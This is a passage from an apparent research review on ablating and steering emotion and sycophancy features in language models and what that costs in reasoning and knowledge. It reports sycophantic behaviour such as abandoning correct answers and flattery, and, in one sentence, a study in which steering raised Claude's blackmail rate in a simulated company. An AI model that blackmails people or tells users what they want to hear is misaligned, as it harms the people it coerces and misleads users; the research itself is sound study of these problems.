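Each doubling of the number of neurons lowered the score by roughly another 70 to 100, with no sign of levelling off. Emotion in this model seems to involve many more neurons, so removing it would take a larger edit, which is more likely to damage something else.

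The results for Qwen's attention heads are even weaker. Zeroing one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129, more than the average fall of 107 from zeroing the top-ranked head. Zeroing top-ranked heads had a clearly larger effect than zeroing random ones only when the researchers removed several. With eight heads per layer, the average fall was 512 for top-ranked heads and 323 for random ones. Much of the effect therefore came from general disruption.

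In Llama, the circuits for different emotions overlapped little in neurons (5.6% on average) but considerably in attention heads (45%). Izawa and colleagues had similarly found that the same three heads served all six of their personas. Heads that several emotions share may also carry unrelated information. If so, editing neurons would be safer, but confirming that would require a test of general capability.

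In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) measured how well individual neurons in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, could distinguish one emotion from the others in text. They concluded that emotion was spread widely across neurons and layers instead of being confined to a small group. This does not necessarily contradict the circuit study, because their method finds neurons that respond to emotion in what the model reads, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for neurons that help express it. Many neurons could respond to emotion while only a few produce most of its expression. If so, developers could weaken a model's emotional expression with a small edit and leave most of its understanding of emotion intact.

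### Deleting an emotion subspace

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing removal directly in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They used labelled Reddit comments to compute directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear. Each direction measures one emotion against the average of the others, so the eight add up to zero and span a seven-dimensional subspace. They deleted activity in this subspace at one layer of each of two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, and asked the models to classify tweets as positive or negative.

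Their control is unusually careful. For each text, they first deleted a random seven-dimensional subspace and measured how much this changed the activations. They then deleted just enough of the emotion subspace to produce a change of the same size:

$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^{\top} h$$

The columns of $Q$ are seven perpendicular directions that span the emotion subspace, and $\beta$ is the fraction removed, from 0 to 1. The matched emotion edit lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the random edit did in the smaller model and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

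These losses are small for a task that depends on emotional content, perhaps partly because the edit was incomplete. A random seven-dimensional subspace contains little of an activation, so matching its effect probably meant removing only a fraction of the emotion subspace. The models may also have used sentiment information that lies outside the subspace or reaches later layers by another route. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found a large loss on film reviews when they ablated a sentiment direction.

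Khan and colleagues tested only sentiment, so their results can't show whether emotion features matter for reasoning. *Centered Ablation* (2026) also ablates the directions for "happy", "sad", "angry" and "afraid", in 32 combinations of model and emotion. It checks whether the model can still write stories about the other three emotions and how it responds to 50 general instructions. These checks could show whether an edit affected other emotions or garbled the model's replies, but they don't measure mathematical or logical ability. Running GSM8K with either study's edits, and with random edits of the same size for comparison, would directly test whether the edits harm mathematical reasoning.

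### Shifting emotions and measuring reasoning

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured reasoning. Its system, E-STEER, sets three dimensions of emotion in Qwen3-8B: valence (pleasantness), arousal (intensity), and dominance (the sense of being in control). Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and intense, but anger is higher in dominance.

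The researchers attached a sparse autoencoder to layer 17 and gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotion labels. They selected the features whose activity differed most and kept those that did so consistently across pairs. They then steered along the direction that these features produce in the model's activations. In slightly simplified form, the edit for one dimension is

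$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\delta}{10}\,\lVert h \rVert\, u$$

where $u$ is the direction, $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the activation, $\delta$ is the chosen emotional setting from −10 to 10, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength.

Sun and colleagues tested the model on LogiQA (logic questions), HumanEval (coding tasks) and MATH (competition-style problems). They also built a simple agent with separate modules for planning a task, choosing between plans and answers, and carrying out the steps. They tested the agent on science questions, questions that require combining information from several documents, and tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

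For all three dimensions, success was highest at moderate settings and lower at the extremes. The table shows the best settings and their gains over the neutral setting of zero.

| Dimension | Best setting, single questions | Gain | Best setting, agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Positive, but closer to neutral on harder tasks | 3.4% | −3 | 16.0% |
| Arousal | +3 | 4.7% | +3 | 16.7% |
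| Dominance | −6 on easier tasks, +3 on harder ones | Up to 14.5% | +3 | 28.0% |

The gains seem to be relative, because Sun and colleagues elsewhere describe a rise from 57.5% to 60.7% as an improvement of 5.6%. From the same starting point, the 4.7% gain at moderate arousal would be about 2.7 percentage points. Some of each gain may be luck, because they picked the best of several settings after seeing the scores. But the benefit of mildly positive valence probably isn't just luck, because it appeared again in gpt-oss-20B, where accuracy on logic questions rose from 54.5% to 57.1%.

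Some of the variation may come from unfinished answers. The model produced a usable answer within the length limit 33.1% more often with positive valence than with negative valence. If unfinished answers counted as wrong, negative valence would lower the score even when the reasoning up to that point was sound. This could still be a real effect of emotion, since a model portraying a dejected character might give up sooner, as the persona account predicts.

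We would also expect an inverted U if emotion had no special role, because the most extreme settings are also the largest edits. Sun and colleagues tested this on LogiQA by replacing the emotion features with random ones, which reduced the variation in performance across settings by 70.9% overall. For valence, the gap between the best and worst settings was 34.1% of the average score with the emotion features, 6.6% with half of them replaced, and 3.4% with all of them replaced.

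The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain most of the effect on LogiQA, assuming the researchers scaled the random edits the same way. But the control doesn't account for how much activations normally vary along each direction. Edits along directions with high variance tend to do more harm, and the emotion features may lie along such directions while the random ones don't. Random features that vary as much as the emotion features would be a stricter comparison.

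The best emotional setting also depended on what the researchers measured. The agent performed best with slightly negative valence, mostly because it helped with planning. This setting also reduced the rate of unsafe outputs by 52.7% compared with neutral. Stories were most relevant and coherent when the model was set to be somewhat calm and confident.

### Why shifting an emotion isn't removing it

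In E-STEER, a setting of zero means the edit adds nothing, so the "neutral" model is the ordinary model with all its emotion features at their usual values. A negative valence setting makes the representation more unpleasant rather than removing valence. Every setting on the curve therefore describes a model that still has its emotion features.

Removing an emotion also destroys information that shifting it preserves. Suppose one text produces a reading of 3 along the valence direction and another produces −1.

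| Edit | Cheerful text | Gloomy text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Shift by −3 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the shift, both readings are lower, but later layers can still use the difference between them to distinguish the texts. Ablation removes that difference, at least along this direction. If the model uses valence to distinguish a promising line of reasoning from a failing one, a shift might bias that assessment, but ablation would remove the signal.

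It is therefore hard to predict from E-STEER what removal would do. Performance changed only modestly between neighbouring moderate settings, so setting every reading to a typical value might do little harm. But if the model relies on differences between readings, removal could do more harm than any moderate shift. Sun and colleagues only shifted the selected features and did not set them to zero on the same tasks, which would have allowed them to compare removal with shifting.

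### Emotional text and reading comprehension

A model's emotion features respond to what it reads, so another way to study them is to change the emotional tone of the text. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) built a set of 14,400 factual questions about passages from old books, divided equally among nine tones. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 48% of the questions about neutral passages, 36% of those about happy passages and 31% of those about angry ones. After fine-tuning on this kind of question, its scores rose to 58%, 45% and 42%.

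In the same study, the model's attention was most widely spread in excited passages and more local in sad and surprised ones. A classifier using only measures of attention could identify a passage's tone with 86% accuracy. Similar measures predicted fairly well whether the model would answer correctly.

The passages differ in length as well as tone. Neutral ones average 177 words, while the other categories average 44 to 77. Length affects how far attention can spread, so it could explain part of the difference between neutral and emotional passages. The questions also vary by passage, and some may be harder than others.

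*TEMPER* (2026) avoids most of these issues by rewriting each problem in emotional language without changing the mathematics. On GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the emotional versions lowered accuracy in all 18 models tested, by 2 to 10 points depending on the model and dataset. Rewriting the emotional versions in neutral language corrected 70% of the errors they had introduced. Telling the model to ignore emotional language was not an adequate substitute.

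These results suggest that removing emotion features might improve reasoning on emotional text. But emotional wording also adds irrelevant details, which might distract a model whether or not it represents the emotion. Researchers could separate the two explanations by ablating the emotion directions while the model reads the emotional version. If accuracy returned to its level on the neutral version, the emotion features would probably be the cause of the drop.

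Reichman and colleagues fine-tuned models on versions of the same passage rewritten in different tones. They subtracted the emotion subspace from the activations and penalised any remaining difference between two versions. The model could still represent tone within that subspace, but the penalty pushed the rest of its activations to be the same whatever the tone.

This method raised average accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of model and training set, by 0.2 to 6.8 points. It also helped on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with neutral passages. A model can apparently keep emotional tone more separate from content without getting worse at reading, and it sometimes gets better.

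The one consistent exception was a drop of 5 to 8 points in accuracy, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, when the researchers both trained and tested models on their own emotional passages. Most of this drop seems to come from the rewritten training passages, because using them without the penalty lowered accuracy even more in two of the three models. The method keeps the emotion subspace, so it can't show what happens when a model loses that subspace.

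### Induced emotions and decisions

Emotion features can also change what a model chooses. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a series of choices from behavioural economics. One type of question offered a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value.

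The researchers induced emotions either by describing them in the prompt or by steering the model's activations. When the prompt told the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Steering towards fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the expected winnings rose. In its written reasoning, the prompted model reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do, whereas the steered model wrote in a frightened tone.

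Steering and prompting sometimes had opposite effects. Sad people tend to be less averse to gambles with unknown odds. Steering Qwen3 towards sadness also made it less averse to them, but prompting it to be sad made it slightly more averse. Prompting a model to be unemotional might therefore have quite different effects from editing its emotion features. Other decisions barely changed. Neither anger nor sadness made the model rely more on stereotypes, although anger has that effect on people.

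Tak and colleagues also tested whether the model's preferences were consistent, for example whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Inducing an emotion reduced consistency only modestly, though the reduction was larger at higher strengths. The model remained fairly coherent while its tolerance for risk changed a lot. A reasoning benchmark could easily fail to detect that change, much as standard tests failed to detect the poor decision-making of Damasio's patients.

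But the experiment doesn't show how Qwen3 would choose if it lost its emotion features. The researchers added emotions to a model whose ordinary choices were already close to the expected-value rule. Removing fear from a model that showed little of it might change nothing. On many of the tasks, steering had little effect beyond tone unless the model reasoned in writing first, so emotion may influence decisions mainly through the text the model writes before answering. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that success on one kind of test did not reliably carry over to others. An edit can change how a model describes its feelings without changing its behaviour to match.

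### Whether model emotions reorganise processing

How much removing emotion features would harm a model depends partly on what those features are. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross argue that emotions serve both to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a person responds to it. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, they decide faster and they remember signs of danger more readily, and these changes last until the threat has passed.

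Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude seems to track the emotional significance of a conversation, which partly fulfils the first function. But they doubt that its emotion vectors are emotions. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear, for example, looks different from person to person and even from one occasion to the next. So a vector that stands for fear in every context seems to them more like knowledge of what fear means.

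The replication in Gemma 2 27B gives this some support, because much of the emotional geometry was already present in the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the model processes any context. But researchers build an emotion vector by averaging over many texts, and the average would be stable even if the representation varied a lot between texts. A stable vector therefore isn't good evidence that model emotions lack the variability of human ones.

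On the second function, they object that a model's computation for each token has a fixed structure. They see no narrowing of attention, no faster processing and no lasting change in how the model weighs new information. By their account, Anthropic's April 2026 study raised Claude's rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72% by strengthening desperation and suppressing calm. The study measured what the model did, not how its processing changed.

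Some other findings suggest that this claim is too strong. Reichman and colleagues found that attention varies with the tone of a passage, even though the sequence of computations is fixed. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion in a user's prompt remained detectable in a model's activations for hundreds of tokens of its reply. E-STEER changed how often an agent revised its plans, which is closer to a change in strategy than in tone.

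None of this fully meets the standard Goldenberg and Gross set. Any change to a text alters attention, and an emotion can stay detectable without affecting anything. A better test would keep the text the same, steer only the emotion representation, and measure whether attention and the model's reasoning length change consistently across tasks. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body for emotion. They think a group of people can have a collective emotion, so a language model could in principle have an emotion too.

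If an emotion feature only carries information about the context, removing it should mainly harm tasks that need that information, such as classifying sentiment or comforting a user. If it also controls how the model distributes attention or when it abandons a plan, removing it could affect tasks with no emotional content. The harm might be greatest in long tasks where the model has to detect that its approach is failing.

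## Removing sycophancy by editing or training

Researchers edited three small models to reduce sycophancy and then tested them on knowledge and arithmetic, which is close to the experiment that is missing for emotion. The two best edits removed between 32% and 90% of one form of sycophancy. Arithmetic scores mostly held up, but knowledge scores fell by 11% to 20%. Removing sycophancy can also go too far and make a model reject corrections even when the user is right.

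### How researchers measure sycophancy

One common test challenges the model after it has answered. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two small open models, Gemma3-4B and Llama3.2-3B, factual questions from TruthfulQA. They then expressed mild doubt, for example "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Their sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model gives up:

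$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{answers that go from correct to incorrect}}{\text{answers that were correct at first}}$$

It was 40.7% for Gemma and 51.7% for Llama.

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) added a fictitious expert to MMLU questions. The expert endorsed one of the three wrong options before the model answered, and the researchers counted how often the model chose that option. When two experts endorsed the same wrong option, Llama 3.0 8B Instruct chose it 96% of the time.

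Counting agreement can overstate sycophancy, because the model might have chosen the same option anyway. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, therefore asked each question twice, with and without the user's opinion. For each version, they took the score (logit) that the model gave to the option the user favours and subtracted the score of the other option. The difference between the two results is what they call the belief push:

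$$\Delta = s(\text{with belief}) - s(\text{without belief})$$

Suppose the model's preference for the user's option is 2.0 when the prompt states the user's opinion and 0.5 when it doesn't. The belief push is the difference, 1.5. If the preference is 2.0 in both cases, the belief push is zero, even though the model agrees with the user.

Praise and approval need a different measure, because there is often no correct answer to compare with. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* describes a study in *Science* that compared 11 AI systems with people on a Reddit advice forum. The study found that the systems endorsed a person's actions 49% more often than the forum users did, including in cases that involved deception or illegal conduct.

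### Removing one form can leave the others

Different kinds of sycophantic behaviour don't always share the same features inside a model. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its replies to be progressively more sycophantic, and also progressively less. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity rose steadily as the replies became more sycophantic. The combined activity of these features correlated strongly with flattery (0.75), over-eagerness (0.71) and positive sentiment (0.69). Its correlation with conforming to the user's beliefs and failing to correct false assumptions was only 0.03, lower than the average for random sets of features.

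Editing these features would therefore mostly target flattery, but the method may have missed the other forms of sycophancy. Conformity to the user's beliefs was highest in mildly sycophantic replies and dropped in the most extreme ones, which were mostly praise, so a search for features that rise steadily with sycophancy would tend to miss it. Failure to correct false assumptions was rare at every level, so there was little variation to correlate with the features.

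The replies that Genadi and colleagues print show the reverse case, in which the edit changed what the model asserted but not its deferential manner. After they steered Gemma away from abandoning correct answers, it still told the user, "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies," before repeating its original, correct answer about dinosaurs.

Making only a chatbot's tone more neutral could also leave the harm of sycophancy in place. ScienceAlert describes a study in which people who discussed personal conflicts with an over-affirming chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The results did not change when the researchers made the delivery more neutral but kept the content the same.

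*« Tu as raison »* (Claessens, 2026) reports on an EMNLP 2026 study in which researchers found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement, and could adjust each with little effect on the others. If this holds widely, an edit could in principle remove sycophantic agreement without stopping the model from agreeing with users who are right.

Reports about "curbing sycophancy" therefore need to specify which form they mean. In October 2026, *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026) covered a method that Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech had published in *ACM AI Letters* on 30 September. The article introduces the problem with chatbots that answer "excellent question" to even the silliest question. A model could stop giving such praise and still give up correct answers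 under pressure.

### Steering attention heads

Genadi and colleagues looked for where in a model they could detect that it was about to abandon a correct answer. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a component's activations whether a reply will be sycophantic. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on the MLPs reached 97.3% around layer 10. Among attention heads, the signal was concentrated in a few in the middle layers. These heads attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while other heads attended more evenly to the whole conversation.

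The researchers also used each probe's direction to steer the model away from sycophancy. The table shows accuracy before and after the challenge, and the percentage of correct answers that the model abandoned.

| Condition | Gemma before | Gemma after | Gemma abandoned | Llama before | Llama after | Llama abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 52.4% | 42.6% | 40.7% | 51.8% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
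| Instruction to stay truthful | 62.8% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 58.5% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in heads | 50.0% | 42.7% | 45.1% | 54.2% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads | 54.8% | 53.6% | 34.4% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 50.0% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 53.8% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 51.8% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 52.4% | 39.0% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models, even though probes on the residual stream could detect sycophancy almost perfectly. A probe can detect information that the model does not use at that point, so accurate detection does not reliably show where an edit will work. Steering whole MLP layers also did more damage. In Llama, editing four MLP layers lowered accuracy before the challenge from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several layers often produced repetitive nonsense. Izawa and colleagues had similarly found that a few attention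 heads were usually the best place to edit a persona.

The result for Llama is much stronger than the one for Gemma. If the test set had 164 questions, which fits the published percentages, Llama abandoned 44 of 85 correct answers before the edit and 21 of 84 after it. That drop is well beyond chance, while Gemma's drop from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90 could be due to chance. The random edit also lowered Llama's rate by nine points, so part of the improvement may not be specific to sycophancy.

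Accuracy before the challenge barely changed when the researchers steered the heads, so steering had little effect on factual recall, the only general ability the experiment measured. Genadi and colleagues used MMLU and ARC-Challenge only to measure how often the models abandoned their answers. On MMLU, steering lowered this rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. In Llama, the instruction alone lowered it about as much, to 58.3%.

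Holding on to a correct answer also seems partly separate from knowing it. In Gemma, steering along a "truthful" direction from earlier research made answers more accurate but did not stop the model from abandoning them. Steering along the sycophancy direction helped the model keep its answers but did not make them more accurate. The two directions were slightly opposed (average similarity −0.22). These results resemble a double dissociation in neuropsychology, although both edits acted on the same kind of question and shared about a third of the most relevant heads.

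### Conditional and constant edits

Hassani and colleagues ran the broadest test of which capabilities a model keeps after sycophancy is removed. They tested three mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite. In these models, layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only some of them.

The researchers first looked for the components through which the user's belief affects the answer. Each question had matched versions, one with the user's opinion and one without. They took a component's activation from the version without the opinion and put it into the version with the opinion. If the model's preference moved back, the component was necessary for the effect. They also did the reverse, to test whether the component alone could produce the effect. The components that passed were all in the upper half of the network and included between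 eight and thirteen attention heads per model.

Next, they computed a belief direction from the matched versions, holding the answer in the prompt fixed so that the direction would not simply represent a particular option. They compared two ways of subtracting it. The constant edit is ordinary steering. The conditional edit is ablation with an adjustable strength. It subtracts $c$ times the activation's projection onto the direction, so $c = 1$ is plain ablation. They also trained a gate for each component that sets how much to subtract based on the activation, while keeping the model's own weights frozen.

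They report each benchmark score as a percentage of the unedited model's score, so 100% means no change.

| Edit | Model | Belief push removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | OLMoE | 42% | 72% | 92% | 101% |
| Constant | Qwen | 31% | 65% | 93% | 98% |
| Constant | Granite | 38% | 75% | 99% | 93% |
| Conditional | OLMoE | 77% | 100% | 86% | 102% |
| Conditional | Qwen | 87% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
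| Conditional | Granite | 60% | 103% | 80% | 66% |
| Learned gate | OLMoE | 90% | 115% | 82% | 98% |
| Learned gate | Qwen | 63% | 111% | 85% | 96% |
| Learned gate | Granite | 32% | 115% | 89% | 96% |

The 90% figure comes from one method in one model, and the same method removed only 32% in Granite. In most cases, though, the conditional methods removed more of the belief push than the constant edit did and lowered GSM8K scores far less.

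They did more harm on MMLU. Hassani and colleagues explain the advantage of conditional edits by saying that these leave an activation almost unchanged when it carries no belief. MMLU questions contain no user opinion, so on this explanation their scores should hardly have moved. They fell by 11% to 20%, even though the training of the gate included a penalty for losing factual knowledge. (The constant edit also removed less of the belief push, and a version strong enough to match the others might have cost more.)

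A loss of this size is larger than it may look, because guessing gives a score of 25% on MMLU. If the unedited model answered 50% of the questions correctly, 82% of that score would be 41%. The margin above guessing would fall from 25 points to 16, or by about a third.

One possible reason for the loss is shared representations: the belief direction may also carry something the model uses to choose between options on ordinary questions. The edit may also have been too strong, since the researchers tried values of $c$ up to 10. They did not include a random edit of the same size in their comparison, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

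The steady GSM8K scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers turned the problems into multiple-choice questions and read the answer from a single token, which was also the only token they edited. The model therefore read each problem without any edit and never wrote out its working. Raj's results showed that multiple-choice scores can stay steady while written arithmetic gets worse. Hassani and colleagues do not interpret scores above 100% as better reasoning, and mention low baselines as one possible cause.

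In this experiment, asking the model to be objective increased the belief push by 8% to 29%. In the head-steering study, a similar instruction left Gemma's sycophancy rate unchanged and clearly lowered Llama's. Bohacek and colleagues found that their best instruction reduced sycophancy as much as their best edit. Instructions are easy to try, but their effects seem too unpredictable for a general remedy.

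### Low sycophancy can come from guessing

Neither the cascading-features study nor the token-level study shows whether models retain their general abilities. Bohacek and colleagues evaluated their edit for sycophancy and the resources needed to run it, but not for knowledge or reasoning. One of their examples gives some reason for concern. The steered model answers "C" to a question with only two options, A and B, in a reply they present as a success.

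Nguyen and colleagues report much larger reductions. They found the five tokens in each prompt that contributed most to a sycophantic answer, then measured how the model's activation changed when they replaced those tokens with blanks. They averaged these changes to get a steering direction. Steering with it reduced how often Llama 3.0 8B Instruct chose the experts' wrong option from 96.1% to 25.1%.

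But 25% is also the rate that guessing among four options would give. A model that simply ignored the expert should do better than that. If it answers correctly with probability $p$ and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick the expert's option by accident at a rate of

$$\frac{1 - p}{3}$$

Sprejer and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers about 64% of MMLU questions correctly without edits, which gives an expected rate of 12% for choosing the expert's option. After steering, the instruction-tuned version chose that option 24.3% of the time at best.

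The same number appears elsewhere in the results. In at least nine of the 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the rate after steering was between 24% and 26%, and it never went lower. Two models ended at exactly 24.3%. A model that always answered with the same letter would produce this pattern, because the researchers tested every wrong option of every question.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the convergence as the model no longer deferring to authority. They chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate and did not report how many answers were correct afterwards, so a loss of the model's ability to answer would explain the results at least as well. The printed formula strengthens this suspicion because it adds the contribution of the most influential tokens to the activation, when one would expect an edit against sycophancy to subtract it.

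### Training against sycophancy

Post-training seems to strengthen sycophancy, so different training might weaken it. With two experts in the prompt, Llama 3.0 8B followed them 61% of the time without instruction tuning and 96% of the time with it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the human feedback used in training, since people who compare replies often prefer the one that agrees with them.

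An early way to reduce sycophancy was to train models on examples in which the user's opinion is no guide to the correct answer. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models which could recognise a wrong sum would still accept it if the user did. They took public language tasks with known answers and added a user's opinion at random, so that a model could learn to judge the claim without relying on the user. A short round of fine-tuning on this data reduced sycophancy on new prompts. The users in the examples are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a model that always disagreed would do badly.

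CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), a news post from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, announced a method by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman that changes the scoring used in training. A linear probe detects signs of sycophancy, and the training penalises them. The method is meant for behaviours that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't discourage enough.

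To limit catastrophic forgetting, some researchers fine-tune only the parts of the model that matter most for sycophancy. Wei Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned less than 5% of a model's components and reported limited or no side effects on general capability. Hassani and colleagues describe a later study by O'Brien and colleagues, who fine-tuned roughly 3% of the MLP neurons and reduced sycophancy as much as broader fine-tuning did, with less data. If changing such a small part of the network is enough, most of the parts that support arithmetic or factual recall can stay unchanged.

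In 2025, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested consistency training, which needs no answers from outside the model. The model first answers a question without any hint of what the user believes. The researchers then train it to give the same answer when the prompt contains such a hint. Another version trains the model's activations to match instead of its words. Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues argue that training on the model's current replies avoids the loss of capability that comes from imitating an older model's outdated replies.

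This is close to training the belief push towards zero, and this goal has the same weakness. A model that gives the same answer whatever the user believes cannot be sycophantic about that answer, but it also can't learn from a user who knows better. If the training examples contain only irrelevant hints, the model might learn to treat everything a user asserts as irrelevant.

### Overcorrection

Conditional editing can overcorrect when the edit is too strong. Suppose an activation has a reading of 3 along the belief direction. At $c = 1$, the edit brings the reading to zero. At $c = 2$, it brings the reading to −3, so the user's opinion counts against an option instead of in its favour. Hassani and colleagues observed this with strong edits, which produced a negative belief push. The model became contrarian, and the user's opinion still determined its answer.

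A model can also become stubborn, keeping its first answer whatever the user says. Many tests would reward this. For example, a hypothetical model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user then challenges every answer. If the model gives up 24 correct answers and corrects 12 wrong ones, it ends with 68. A stubborn version would score higher, with 80, even though it ignored 20 valid challenges. If the user instead knows the subject and challenges only the 20 wrong answers, the first model again corrects 12 and ends with 92, while the stubborn one still has 80.

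Nguyen and colleagues tested only wrong claims, so a model that always contradicted the expert would get a perfect score. Genadi and colleagues challenged wrong answers as well as correct ones. They don't discuss how steering affected the wrong answers, but their published accuracies are enough to calculate this, again assuming 164 questions.

| | Gemma, no edit | Gemma, heads steered | Llama, no edit | Llama, heads steered |
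|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 35 of 86 | 31 of 90 | 44 of 85 | 21 of 84 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 78 | 29 of 74 | 20 of 79 | 18 of 80 |

These results show no clear sign that the models became resistant to correction. Llama abandoned less than half as many correct answers as before and corrected almost as many wrong ones. Gemma corrected more wrong answers than before, which accounts for over half of its higher accuracy after the challenge. These are small numbers, and the challenge only expressed doubt. A harder test would be whether the models correct a wrong answer when a user supplies the right one or an argument for it.

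Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2024) trained models on dialogues in which one speaker tries to persuade another, sometimes towards a correct answer and sometimes away from it. Models trained only to resist persuasion did poorly when they should have accepted it, and the reverse was true of models trained only to accept it. Training on both kinds of dialogue gave the best overall results. Training a model only to resist users is therefore likely to overcorrect for sycophancy, and developers can reduce this by including dialogues in which the user is right.

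A model that rejects valid corrections is less useful to users, but it has not necessarily lost any ability to reason. It can solve GSM8K problems as well as before, and neither GSM8K nor MMLU would reveal the fault, because nobody challenges the model's answers in these tests. To distinguish stubbornness from a loss of reasoning, researchers could take a correction that the model has just rejected and present the same argument in a new conversation, without saying who made it. If the model now recognises the argument as sound, it can still reason about it, and the edit or training has only changed how it treats what users tell it. If it fails again, the edit or training has damaged its ability to reason about the argument.

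## Retraining models to be warmer, colder or calmer

Researchers have retrained chatbots to be colder or calmer with little measured loss of general capability. Chatbots retrained to be warmer made more factual errors, although some of those errors may come from the retraining itself rather than the warmth.

### Warmer replies and more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies to sound warmer, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They compared 50 of the new replies with the originals, then fine-tuned each model on the full set.

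To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used a measure based on GPT-2 that compares how probable a reply is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The test questions covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and medicine (MedQA). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Each question came in 18 versions. Some added a personal remark, such as that the user was sad or that the stakes were high, and half of the 18 added a false belief about the answer. The study analysed over 400,000 responses.

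Before retraining, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions had higher error rates on every task, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The next table shows how the average gap varied with what the user added to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models |
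|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| A remark about what was at stake | 7.42 points |
| Any emotion | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Warm models did about 11 points worse when the user stated a false belief and about 7 points worse when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points depend on the false belief. If warmth and agreement were merely correlated in the training data, warm models should do worse only when the user says something false, so this correlation explains the results only partly.

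Some of the other 7 points may come from a tendency to avoid contradicting anyone, including people outside the conversation. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a user asks whether the moon landings were real, without suggesting an answer, and the warm model replies that opinions differ. But that tendency doesn't explain why the largest increase was on medical questions, which mostly test knowledge and don't involve a popular myth.

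### Percentages and percentage points

Press coverage and the paper itself make three different claims about the size of the effect. The Oxford Internet Institute announced that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The online version of the announcement, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), described them as up to 30% less accurate. The paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher.

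If a model gets 20% of questions wrong and its warm version gets 27.4% wrong, the error rate has risen by 7.4 percentage points. The warm version makes 37% more mistakes and gives about 9% fewer correct answers. A rise of 30 points, to 50%, would mean 150% more mistakes, so "30 per cent more mistakes" is a much weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

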